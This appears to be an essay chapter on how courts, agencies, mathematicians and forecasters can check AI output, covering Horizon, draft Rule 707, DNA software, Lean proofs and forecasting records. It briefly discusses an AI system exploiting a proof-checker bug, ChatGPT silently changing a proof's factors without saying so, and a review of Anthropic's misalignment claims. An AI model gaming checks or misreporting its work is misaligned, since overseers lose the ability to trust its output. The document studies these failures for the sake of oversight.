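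A contradiction is more useful, because it shows that at least one of the answers is wrong, even if the questioner can't tell which. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used this idea to find errors in systems that people could not easily correct. A strong chess program gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. An AI system deciding on bail released a defendant only after the researchers added a crime to his record.

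Gorbett and colleagues extended the method to pairs of models. They asked each model separately about two statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, and no one has to do the arithmetic to know it. But if both accept only the false statement, someone who hasn't done the arithmetic can't tell that they are wrong.

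In tests of 15 models, the method caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. This is a good result for a check that requires no answer key, and an institution can run it on the questions it faces. However, a developer who trains a model to be consistent may remove the contradictions without removing the errors, and the check would then find almost nothing.

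### Judging research proposals

If AI systems are to take over research, somebody has to decide which of their ideas are worth pursuing. There is usually no answer key, so researchers have tested whether models agree with experts. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored proposals that a Claude model had written. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher's scores after the discussion were at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and that researcher was strongly confident in both.

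Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others did about as well as guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The models had some weaknesses. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs that shared a question, they improved by 17 points when the researchers removed the question.

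The expert labels are also opinions, and not very stable ones. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models could not search the web. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The test is better evidence that models cannot yet replace these experts than that they cannot recognise good research.

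Models do much better when experimental results decide who is right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight AI research problems and let them design one experiment after another, while a separate AI system did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert with less than half as much computing for its experiments. Designing experiments is a different task from judging proposals, but the models in *TasteVal* also had the advantage of seeing how each idea had worked out before choosing the next, which those in TASTE did not.

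## Courts and agencies that receive AI output

A court that receives a computer's output usually does not know the right answer, unlike most researchers who test whether a weak judge can oversee a strong model. Since 2000, English criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produces evidence that it was not.

A prosecutor who relied on a computer record once had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished this requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, said it considered the rule impractical. Courts then applied to computers an older presumption that mechanical devices, such as traffic lights, are in working order.

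The Post Office was then installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office blamed the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting. Other authorities also brought cases, and courts convicted more than 900 people in all. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. Her lawyers had suspected a fault in Horizon but never got the records they needed to find it.

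The presumption required defendants like Misra to produce evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the files that contained it. The evidence came out mainly through a civil case brought by 555 claimants. In 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

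The Post Office's failure to disclose problems it knew about was also a cause. But the presumption encouraged courts to treat a generally reliable system as reliable evidence of a particular theft. Suppose 12,000 branches submit monthly accounts, and the software wrongly reports a shortfall in one of every 10,000 accounts. Even that low error rate produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If real thefts were equally rare, half of the reported shortfalls would be false.

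In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It wanted any change to exclude routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings, because making prosecutors prove the reliability of every device would bring back the old difficulties. In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists had proposed a compromise in which the party relying on a computer would first disclose its known faults, error reports and audits. That party would have to prove the computer was reliable only if it could not disclose these records or if they raised doubts. The proposal would have helped Misra a great deal, but it might help less with a language model, whose developer may not have a comparable list of faults.

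### The gap in the American rules

In American federal courts, Rule 702 puts the burden on the side offering an expert, including one who bases an opinion on AI. But the rule does not clearly apply if the AI output comes in without an expert, for instance through a police officer who ran a face-recognition program without knowing how it works. According to Furman, the federal evidence committee's two main worries about such evidence are that faults may be buried in the program and that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. In *Smith v. Arizona*, the defendant had a right to question the absent analyst whose notes the prosecution used, but if a program had produced the results by itself, there would have been no analyst to question.

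The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules responded by drafting a new Rule 707, which it proposed in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025). "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's standards if the same conclusion would have counted as expert testimony from a person. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department opposed. The rule would cover, for example, an AI diagnostic report offered to show that a doctor had missed a disease.

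Several of the five witnesses at the first hearing raised concerns about the draft rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026). The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) noted in its May agenda that it eventually received more than 70 written comments. Of the 59 that arrived by the deadline, only three supported the draft as it stood, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. Many people thought that "machine-generated" was far too broad, and some feared that the rule would make it easier to offer AI evidence without an expert.

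### Four answers to the problem

The Justice Department would prefer no rule. It argues that judges can already demand an expert when they need one, and that parties are not yet offering AI conclusions without an expert. A witness whose testimony is in the hearing papers published by U.S. Courts (2026) searched for such cases in January 2026 and found none involving generative AI.

Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that defenders were already seeing such evidence. Her example was Cellebrite, whose tools copy the contents of phones. A plain copy may not need an expert, but an AI tool that infers someone's main associates from the copy is doing an analyst's job. The law professor Andrea Roth added that a judge could currently admit that inference through a lay witness without testing its reliability. Owens and Roth could be right even though the search for cases failed,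 because there is no ruling to find when a defence lawyer does not object. Judges admitted flawed hair comparisons for decades partly because defence lawyers did not object.

Another group, Lawyers for Civil Justice, which campaigns for changes to court rules, wants to require an expert every time. Its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asked whether anyone could properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) objected that the published draft would probably encourage unreliable evidence. An expert could answer questions about what data the developer used and where the system tends to fail, but might be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. Jurors might also trust the system more because an impressive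 person had vouched for it.

Other commenters thought that unbiased validation tests could be enough, and that an expert might add little. This is close to PCAST's standard for forensic methods. It also seems the most promising approach for systems nobody can fully explain. But the tests have to resemble the case at hand, and the developer must not have changed the system since they were run.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would use the hearsay rule instead. That rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them outside court as proof that it was true. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) explains that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so courts would exclude them by default but could admit some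 under exceptions.

His proposal has the advantage that every trial lawyer already knows how to object to hearsay. It also puts the burden on the party offering the evidence, which English law failed to do with Horizon. However, several hearsay exceptions rest on ideas about people that don't apply to a language model, such as the belief that someone who has just had a shock has no time to invent a lie. The broader exception for trustworthy statements would fit better, but a judge applying it would have to ask much the same questions about reliability as under Rule 702.

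### The 2026 redraft

In May 2026 the committee considered three new versions of Rule 707. The first required an expert to establish that the AI was reliable, and the strictest also required an expert to testify at trial. Members preferred the most flexible version:

- The rule covers "artificial intelligence" rather than everything a machine generates.
- The party offering the output must show that it will help the jury, rests on sufficient data and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case.
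- This ordinarily takes an expert, but in exceptional circumstances the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies.
- The other side must get reasonable notice, so that it has a fair chance to respond.

The committee also drafted advice for judges, who should ask whether the system's training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system. Judges should usually exclude a system's results if nobody can explain how it reaches them, although an expert may overcome this by showing that studies found a low error rate. Judges should also consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. This instruction may offer only weak protection, because judges' instructions had no effect in the mock trial about hair comparison.

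The redraft would improve on the current position, mainly because it requires notice. A defence lawyer who learns about AI evidence on the morning of the trial has no time to find an expert or test the system. But notice would help little if the defendant cannot afford an expert or testing, and the rule would not pay for either.

The committee did not publish the redraft for comment, deciding to hear first from AI specialists and trial lawyers at a meeting that PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* listed for October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described the judiciary's work on AI rules as stalled amid protests from lawyers and judges. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date any version could take effect more than three years away, so federal judges will have to use the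 existing rules until at least 2029. Ontario may move faster. Its civil rules committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence, and Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the committee expected to have the text ready in November.

The American committee is also considering how to handle deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or documents that a party presents as genuine. Under its working draft, a party who calls a recording fake must first produce evidence of fabrication. The other side must then prove that the recording is more likely than not genuine. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could produce that first evidence if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra, the committee's reporter, replied that the circumstances, such as the device a fake came from, might expose it. As with the subpostmasters,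 the person challenging the evidence may not have access to what would discredit it. Such challenges have been rare so far. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had faced one.

### DNA mixtures: read the code or test the program?

Courts have argued for years about how to check a program that does an expert's work. When several people have touched a gun, a laboratory may find a mixture of their DNA that no analyst can separate by eye. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix try many combinations of genetic profiles and weigh each by how well it explains the laboratory's measurements. They then calculate how much more probable the measurements would be if the suspect had contributed to the mixture than if a stranger had. This figure is the likelihood ratio that Goldman's arithmetic requires.

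In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey murder case, the defence wanted to examine the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. Its developer, Mark Perlin, objected that the code was a trade secret and that reading it would be pointless. It had about 170,000 lines, which he estimated would take eight and a half years to read. He thought tests on DNA samples from known people were a better check. An appeals court ordered the prosecution to give the defence's expert access to the code, on condition that the expert kept it confidential.

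A federal appeals court relied on testing in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). The DNA-analysis program STRmix had calculated that the DNA on a gun was 49 million times as probable if Daniel Gissantaner had contributed to it than if he had not. The trial judge excluded the result, but the appeals judges reversed her because studies had tested the program extensively and found few errors. But only about 7% of the DNA in the three-person mixture was attributed to him. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had considered such programs validated for three-person mixtures only when the minor contributor in question supplied at least 20% of the DNA. The appeals judges cited later studies of smaller shares, but the program's own developers had done much of that research.

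Reading a program's code and testing it on known samples can each find faults that the other misses. In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge who now sits on the evidence committee, ordered New York City's medical examiner to let a defence expert see the code of the city's own program. The expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that it left some genetic data out of certain calculations, which the laboratory had not disclosed. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this from published test results. But tests on known samples can reveal wrong scientific assumptions that someone reading perfectly written code may not notice.

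Running two programs on the same evidence is another check. William Thompson described a federal case in which both STRmix and TrueAllele favoured the defendant. STRmix calculated that the evidence was 24 times as probable if he had not contributed DNA as if he had, while TrueAllele's figure was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million. Both programs had passed validation studies. A juror who heard only one number would not have known how much it depended on the choice of program.

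Testing a large language model seems more useful than reading its code. Its behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set in training, and an expert who reads them will learn very little about why it gave a particular answer. A defendant would gain more from questioning the same version of the model thousands of times, on cases like his own with known answers. Court-ordered "access" to an AI system should probably mean this kind of testing, along with the developer's records of past errors.

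### Experts who consult a chatbot

Rule 707 would not apply when an expert testifies, and experts now use chatbots. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a family trust, the expert Charles Ranson used Microsoft's Copilot to check his damages calculation. He could not remember what he had typed or say what sources Copilot had used. The judge, Jonathan Schopf, asked Copilot on three court computers what a $250,000 investment in a certain fund would have grown to. He received three different answers, from about $948,000 to $951,000.

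The answers differed by only about 0.3%, but the question has one correct answer, so at least two of them were wrong. Schopf could see this without financial training. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it and that the court should hold a hearing on whether to admit it. He had also found other faults in Ranson's calculations, so the chatbot's answers were not the only reason for his decision.

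Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, submitted a sworn statement defending a Minnesota law against deepfakes. The statement cited two articles that do not exist, which GPT-4o had invented while he was drafting. The other side could not find the articles, and in January 2025 the judge excluded the statement. The false citations were easy to expose because anyone can look up an article. If GPT-4o had instead misinterpreted a real study in a plausible way, the other side would have needed an expert to notice.

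In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, recommended that experts disclose any AI that shaped their evidence. Its report also covered witness statements and people who represent themselves, according to *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026). Disclosure gives the other side's lawyer something specific to ask about, which the lawyers in the Massachusetts drug cases did not have. But an expert may not realise how much a chatbot's first draft influenced her conclusions. Ranson could not have given a useful answer even if he had disclosed everything he remembered. Experts should therefore also record their questions and the chatbot's replies, so that an opponent can repeat the questions.

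### Reasons an agency can give to a court

A regulatory agency that relies on AI may have to defend its decision in court. American courts set aside arbitrary regulations. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision on car safety, an agency has had to show that it examined the relevant data and that its choice follows from the facts it found. The judge decides only whether the agency reasoned properly, not whether the regulation is right.

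Cary Coglianese, an administrative law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that courts will not accept an AI system's answer as a reason for a rule if the agency has not validated the system, because the agency would have no grounds for believing the answer. But Coglianese and David Lehr have also argued that an agency need not explain every internal step of an algorithm. They say it can explain the algorithm's purpose, the data it uses and how well it performed in tests.

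Courts have treated older computer models in much the same way. In 1994 a federal appeals court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's classification of an industrial chemical as a high-risk air pollutant. The agency had used a general model of how gases spread, although the manufacturers had evidence that the chemical did not behave like a gas. The judges could see, without needing to understand the mathematics, that the agency had not explained why the model fitted this chemical. A language model has no list of assumptions to check against the facts, so a court would have less to examine apart from the tests.

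Agencies already use AI on the evidence they receive from the public. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to classify comments on proposed rules as supportive, opposed or neutral, and that the Department of Transportation also uses AI to sort comments. A misclassified comment will rarely matter, because agencies do not decide by counting votes. The greater danger is overlooking one engineer's serious objection among thousands of form letters. The law requires agencies to answer significant objections, and a court could overturn a rule because staff never saw one. Staff could estimate how often the tool misses such objections by reading a random sample of comments themselves.

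### The FDA's framework for drug companies

The FDA has set out more precisely what would make it believe an AI model. In January 2025 it published draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance has seven steps:

1. State the question the model will help answer.
2. Define the model's exact role, including what other evidence will bear on the question.
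3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much influence the model has and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible enough for that role.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough.

In one of the FDA's examples, a company wants to use a model to identify patients at low risk of a life-threatening reaction to a drug. Those patients could go home after taking it, while others stay in hospital. If the model alone determines who goes home, the risk is high, since a patient wrongly sent home could die. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of an injectable drug. A wrong amount could also be harmful, but the company independently measures samples of the vials before releasing them. The model therefore has less influence on the decision,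 so the FDA would ask for less proof.

If a model falls short at the last step, the company can improve it or add other evidence so that the model has less influence. Adding evidence is a sensible way to limit the stakes, because the company can then use a model of uncertain quality without letting it decide anything important. Under the guidance, credibility applies to a defined role, so a company also can't use a good score on one task to justify using the model for another.

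However, the company still builds the model, tests it and reports the results. It could try many test sets and report the best result, just as drug makers published their favourable trials. This is harder if the FDA has seen the plan before the tests, and the agency encourages companies to discuss their plans with it early. An FDA statistician could go further by testing the model on patients whose data the company has never had.

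In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff a chatbot called Elsa to help with reviews and other work. The following month, some employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that did not exist. A reviewer can catch an invented study by looking it up, but she may not save much time if she has to check everything.

### Summaries for intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies adopted AI largely because they collect far more than people can read. The CIA built Osiris, a tool that summarises public and commercially available material, cites its sources and answers follow-up questions. By 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using it, according to the Associated Press.

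An analyst who receives such a summary can check whether the cited sources support it, but she can't easily check what it left out. The doubts about Curveball were in messages that most analysts never saw, and a tool that searched every office's files might have brought them together. It might also have reduced a CIA station's warning to half a sentence, or dropped it because a hundred other reports presented him as credible. Those reports all came from Curveball himself, so a summary that counted them as independent evidence would repeat the analysts' mistake.

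Summaries can also create false corroboration. If analysts at two agencies read the same model's summary and reach the same conclusion, their agreement adds little evidence, even if they have never spoken. A grader using the Admiralty Code could wrongly rate the claim as confirmed unless she knows that both relied on the model. In October 2024 the US government prohibited national security agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output without clearly warning readers. That rule would not cover an analyst who writes her own report after reading only what the model selected, although her readers would need to know this just as much.

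Directive 203 already requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources. When a model has selected the material, they could also state which files it searched and how much of the original material a person read. An agency could also have a second analyst read a random sample of the raw reports without the summary and record what the model missed. The Gujarat regulator's unannounced repeat measurements worked on the same principle. The check would use some of the time the tool saves, but without it the agency would have no measure of how often the model leaves out something important.

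## Proof checking, forecasting records and outside inspection of AI

Mathematicians can check an AI system's work with less effort than it would take to reread the material the system used. They can have the system write its proof in a language that a computer can verify step by step, and then it hardly matters whether the system is honest or usually right.

### How a proof assistant works

Even expert mathematicians have sometimes had to take a proof partly on trust. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. A team of referees worked on it for years and said they were 99% certain it was right, but they could not check everything. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, meaning one in which a computer checks every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026) reports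 in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof took about 20 years of human labour and 500,000 lines. AI has made writing formal proofs much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its AI had generated 13 million lines in 11 days.

Lean is the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. It works roughly as follows:

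1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language, using definitions from a shared library.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof in the same language.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps.
4. A fairly small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by a fixed rule. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

As in an interactive proof, the person checking does not need to trust the prover. She doesn't need to understand the argument either. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this lets mathematicians work with people they have never met. More than 700 people have contributed to Lean's main library, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems. A contributor can use a stranger's theorem because Lean's kernel has checked it, whereas Hardwig's physicists had to trust 98 co-authors.

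The same goes for a proof by a machine. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians rushed to check it with a program he had just created, and they did not have to ask how good the AI's earlier proofs had been.

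### Can people trust the checker?

A Lean file can look finished even when the writer has left a gap or added an axiom that assumes what the proof should show. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating unreviewed AI proofs as if their writer were trying to deceive the reader. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes both problems. For the strictest check, a person writes the theorem statement in a separate file. A tool then runs the AI's code in isolation, checks the proof with more than one kernel and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

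The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. It passed Lean's kernel because of a programming error, and it also passed an independent checker. In response, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

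The history of the two bugs is more reassuring. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that they were unrelated, and that the independent checker's bug had been fixed about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. The false proof had passed an out-of-date version of the checker. De Moura, who created Lean, says his team had a fix ready within an hour of hearing about the Lean bug.

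Lean's developers have since tried to make it less likely that two checkers will fail together. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote a new kernel called con-leche and a proof that its checking method never accepts a contradiction. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, which hardly any mathematician doubts. The software that turns con-leche into a working program could still have a bug, so Breitner also had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Rust's tools are very unlikely to have the same bug. An institution that consults several language models has much less reason to think that their errors are independent.

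Some people worry that an AI system will look for a bug in the checker instead of doing the harder work of finding a proof. Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI system try this without someone asking it to.

Size is a more ordinary obstacle, since anyone may check a very large proof but few people have the equipment. A reviewer for Xena, a blog about mathematics in Lean, tried to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave the reviewer access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions another project with more than 50 million lines and says that the current way of running independent checkers can't handle projects of that size.

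### Does the formal statement mean what it should?

The kernel checks that a proof proves the statement in the file, but it cannot check that the statement is the one the author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. Someone might write in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This statement looks like the theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

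People would notice that mistake, because the statement is false and nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had required n to be both more than 3 and less than 2, the theorem would be true because no such n exists. The kernel would accept a one-line proof, and a reader who looked only at the result would think Fermat's Last Theorem had a very short proof.

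A knowledgeable person can usually check a short formal statement against the original theorem. But the statement of a modern theorem may depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. An AI system wrote the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions needed to understand the theorem's formal statement. A post on the Xena blog says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most complicated definitions.

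Xena argues that the system's proof of the statement is the best evidence that the statement is right. This is a good argument against many mistakes. If the definition of one group were simply wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But the argument doesn't exclude a definition that is too broad, because a list that covers too much is easier to prove complete.

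Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often AI systems translate a statement wrongly. They had an agent based on GPT-5.2 write 227 statements from university textbooks in Lean. Lean accepted 87% of the translations as properly formed, but two AI judges accepted only 58% as faithful to the original. Human reviewers examined the translations that only Lean had accepted and confirmed that most were wrong. At least 24% of all the translations were well-formed but had the wrong meaning. Letting the agent see Lean's error messages helped it produce more well-formed translations, but nearly half of this gain consisted of translations that the judges rejected.

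Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, passed 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those by Claude Opus 5.5. A review of the 54 well-formed translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected found only four real errors, so the judge was making more mistakes than the translators. However, the reviewers were Claude Opus 5.5 and another OpenAI model, which may overlook the same kinds of errors that the translators make. Zhang and colleagues had compared these reviewers with people, but on other systems' translations.

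### The October manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal AI model. They reported progress on 372 problems, and about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. No journal could have refereed them all quickly. The next day OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction.

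None of the three manuscripts had Lean code. This alone is weak evidence that Lean code helps, since more than half of all the manuscripts had none and there was really only one error. A better reason to think Lean would have caught the error is that its kernel checks every sign. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

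Lean code may also leave out the main result of the manuscript it accompanies, as Xena found for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Someone who wants to rely on the main result still has to read the Lean statement or ask somebody who can.

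Even when the code does prove the main theorem, the written argument may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, as setting x to 0 shows. When they asked for a Lean version of this argument, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change. Lean accepted the result, which confirmed the theorem but did not test the written proof.

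Bastounis and colleagues found similar discrepancies in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. For instance, the paper states an estimate that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, which makes it weaker. They accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. But a mathematician who used the stronger estimate in other work would be relying on a result that Lean had not checked.

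Many institutions would be satisfied with a correct conclusion, so their greater problem is that they can rarely state their questions precisely enough for a proof assistant. Nobody can express in Lean the claim that acetaminophen causes autism, or that Curveball is telling the truth. Software is more promising, because a proof assistant can check that a program meets a specification. Such a proof might have ruled out some of the false shortfalls in the Post Office's Horizon system, but it would not have covered remote changes by Fujitsu's staff unless the specification had included them.

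### An answer that anyone can test

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check without a formal proof. In 2000 the American standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that many computers now use for digital signatures. A published procedure derives part of each curve from a number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining their origin, so some people suspected that it had picked curves it secretly knew how to break. Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the suspicion had some basis, because the NSA had planted a weakness in another standard.

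The only clue was the testimony of Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee who died in 2023. He had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but nobody who searched for the phrase found it. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) announced that the seeds actually came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started with the time on a computer's clock. An internal Claude model had worked this out in under half an hour.

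The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, wrote his own version of the procedure and obtained the same seeds. A 160-bit seed has more than 10⁴⁷ possible values, while 1997 and 1998 together contain only about 63 million seconds, so a match with a clock reading from those years could hardly be a coincidence. Anyone who can program can repeat the test, so nobody has to take the word of Claude, Anthropic or Valsorda.

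Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, also reported that the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and that he could not work out why the others are missing. Somebody could in principle have tried many clock times and kept the curves they liked. The discovery makes a deliberate weakness much less likely, but it does not prove that the curves are safe.

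### Forecasting records

Most advice to institutions comes with no such test, but if it includes forecasts, someone can record how accurate they turn out to be. The forecasting website Metaculus has run contests for AI systems and people. AI systems took the top two places in its Metaculus Cup in September 2026, which no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

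*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. On Metaculus's usual logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead means giving about 22% more probability to what actually happened, such as 61% instead of 50%, while a 0.26-point lead means giving about 0.3% more.

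Bots can answer far more questions than a team of professionals, so an agency could have them forecast its own short-term questions for a few months and score the results. The agency should score the system it intends to use, since a single bot may do worse than a team of ten bots. It also has to start a new record when the developer replaces the model. Old questions are a fair test of the new model only if its training data did not include the outcomes.

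An AI system's good record on questions that resolve within months provides little evidence of how well it forecasts rare events, however many times it has been right. Suppose a system consistently puts the probability of a type of disaster at a tenth of its true value. The table shows how many separate forecasts someone would need to collect for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such disaster, and how much the error would worsen the system's average Brier score. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

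| True probability | System's forecast | Forecasts needed | Increase in Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1% | 29 | 0.0081 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 299 | 0.00008 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 2,995 | 0.0000008 |

The system could misjudge the probability of a one-in-a-thousand disaster by a factor of ten and still have an almost perfect score. A logarithmic score penalises the mistake more heavily, but only after the disaster happens. By then the institution may have relied on the forecast for years.

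Nobody can score a forecast about 2040 until 2040, when the model that made it will probably be long out of use. Short-term questions can be scored sooner, but they reward a forecaster for following the news and for recognising that most things stay the same for a few months. These skills count for less over decades. The gap between Tetlock's political experts and the Canadian analysts is consistent with this.

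### Grading an adviser on one's own work

Much of the work institutions want from advisers is not forecasting. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and had people grade the results against the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

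The grades also differed from what standard tests would suggest. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but on Epoch's own work Astra averaged 65%, 17 points lower than Fable. Their benchmark scores would have given an institution little basis for choosing between them. This was one organisation's work, graded by its own standards, so the ranking could be different in a hospital or a ministry, which is a good reason for a hospital to run its own test.

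Epoch's staff could grade the models' work because they already knew how to do it themselves. In research tasks, they noticed that models settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. A reader without the staff's knowledge might have missed these problems. The models would have been poor graders because they preferred their own output to better work by people.

### What an inspector found at Anthropic

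When nobody can check an AI system's answers or score its record, outsiders can still examine how its developer tests and monitors it. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which its models pursue aims nobody intended. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment in October as *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

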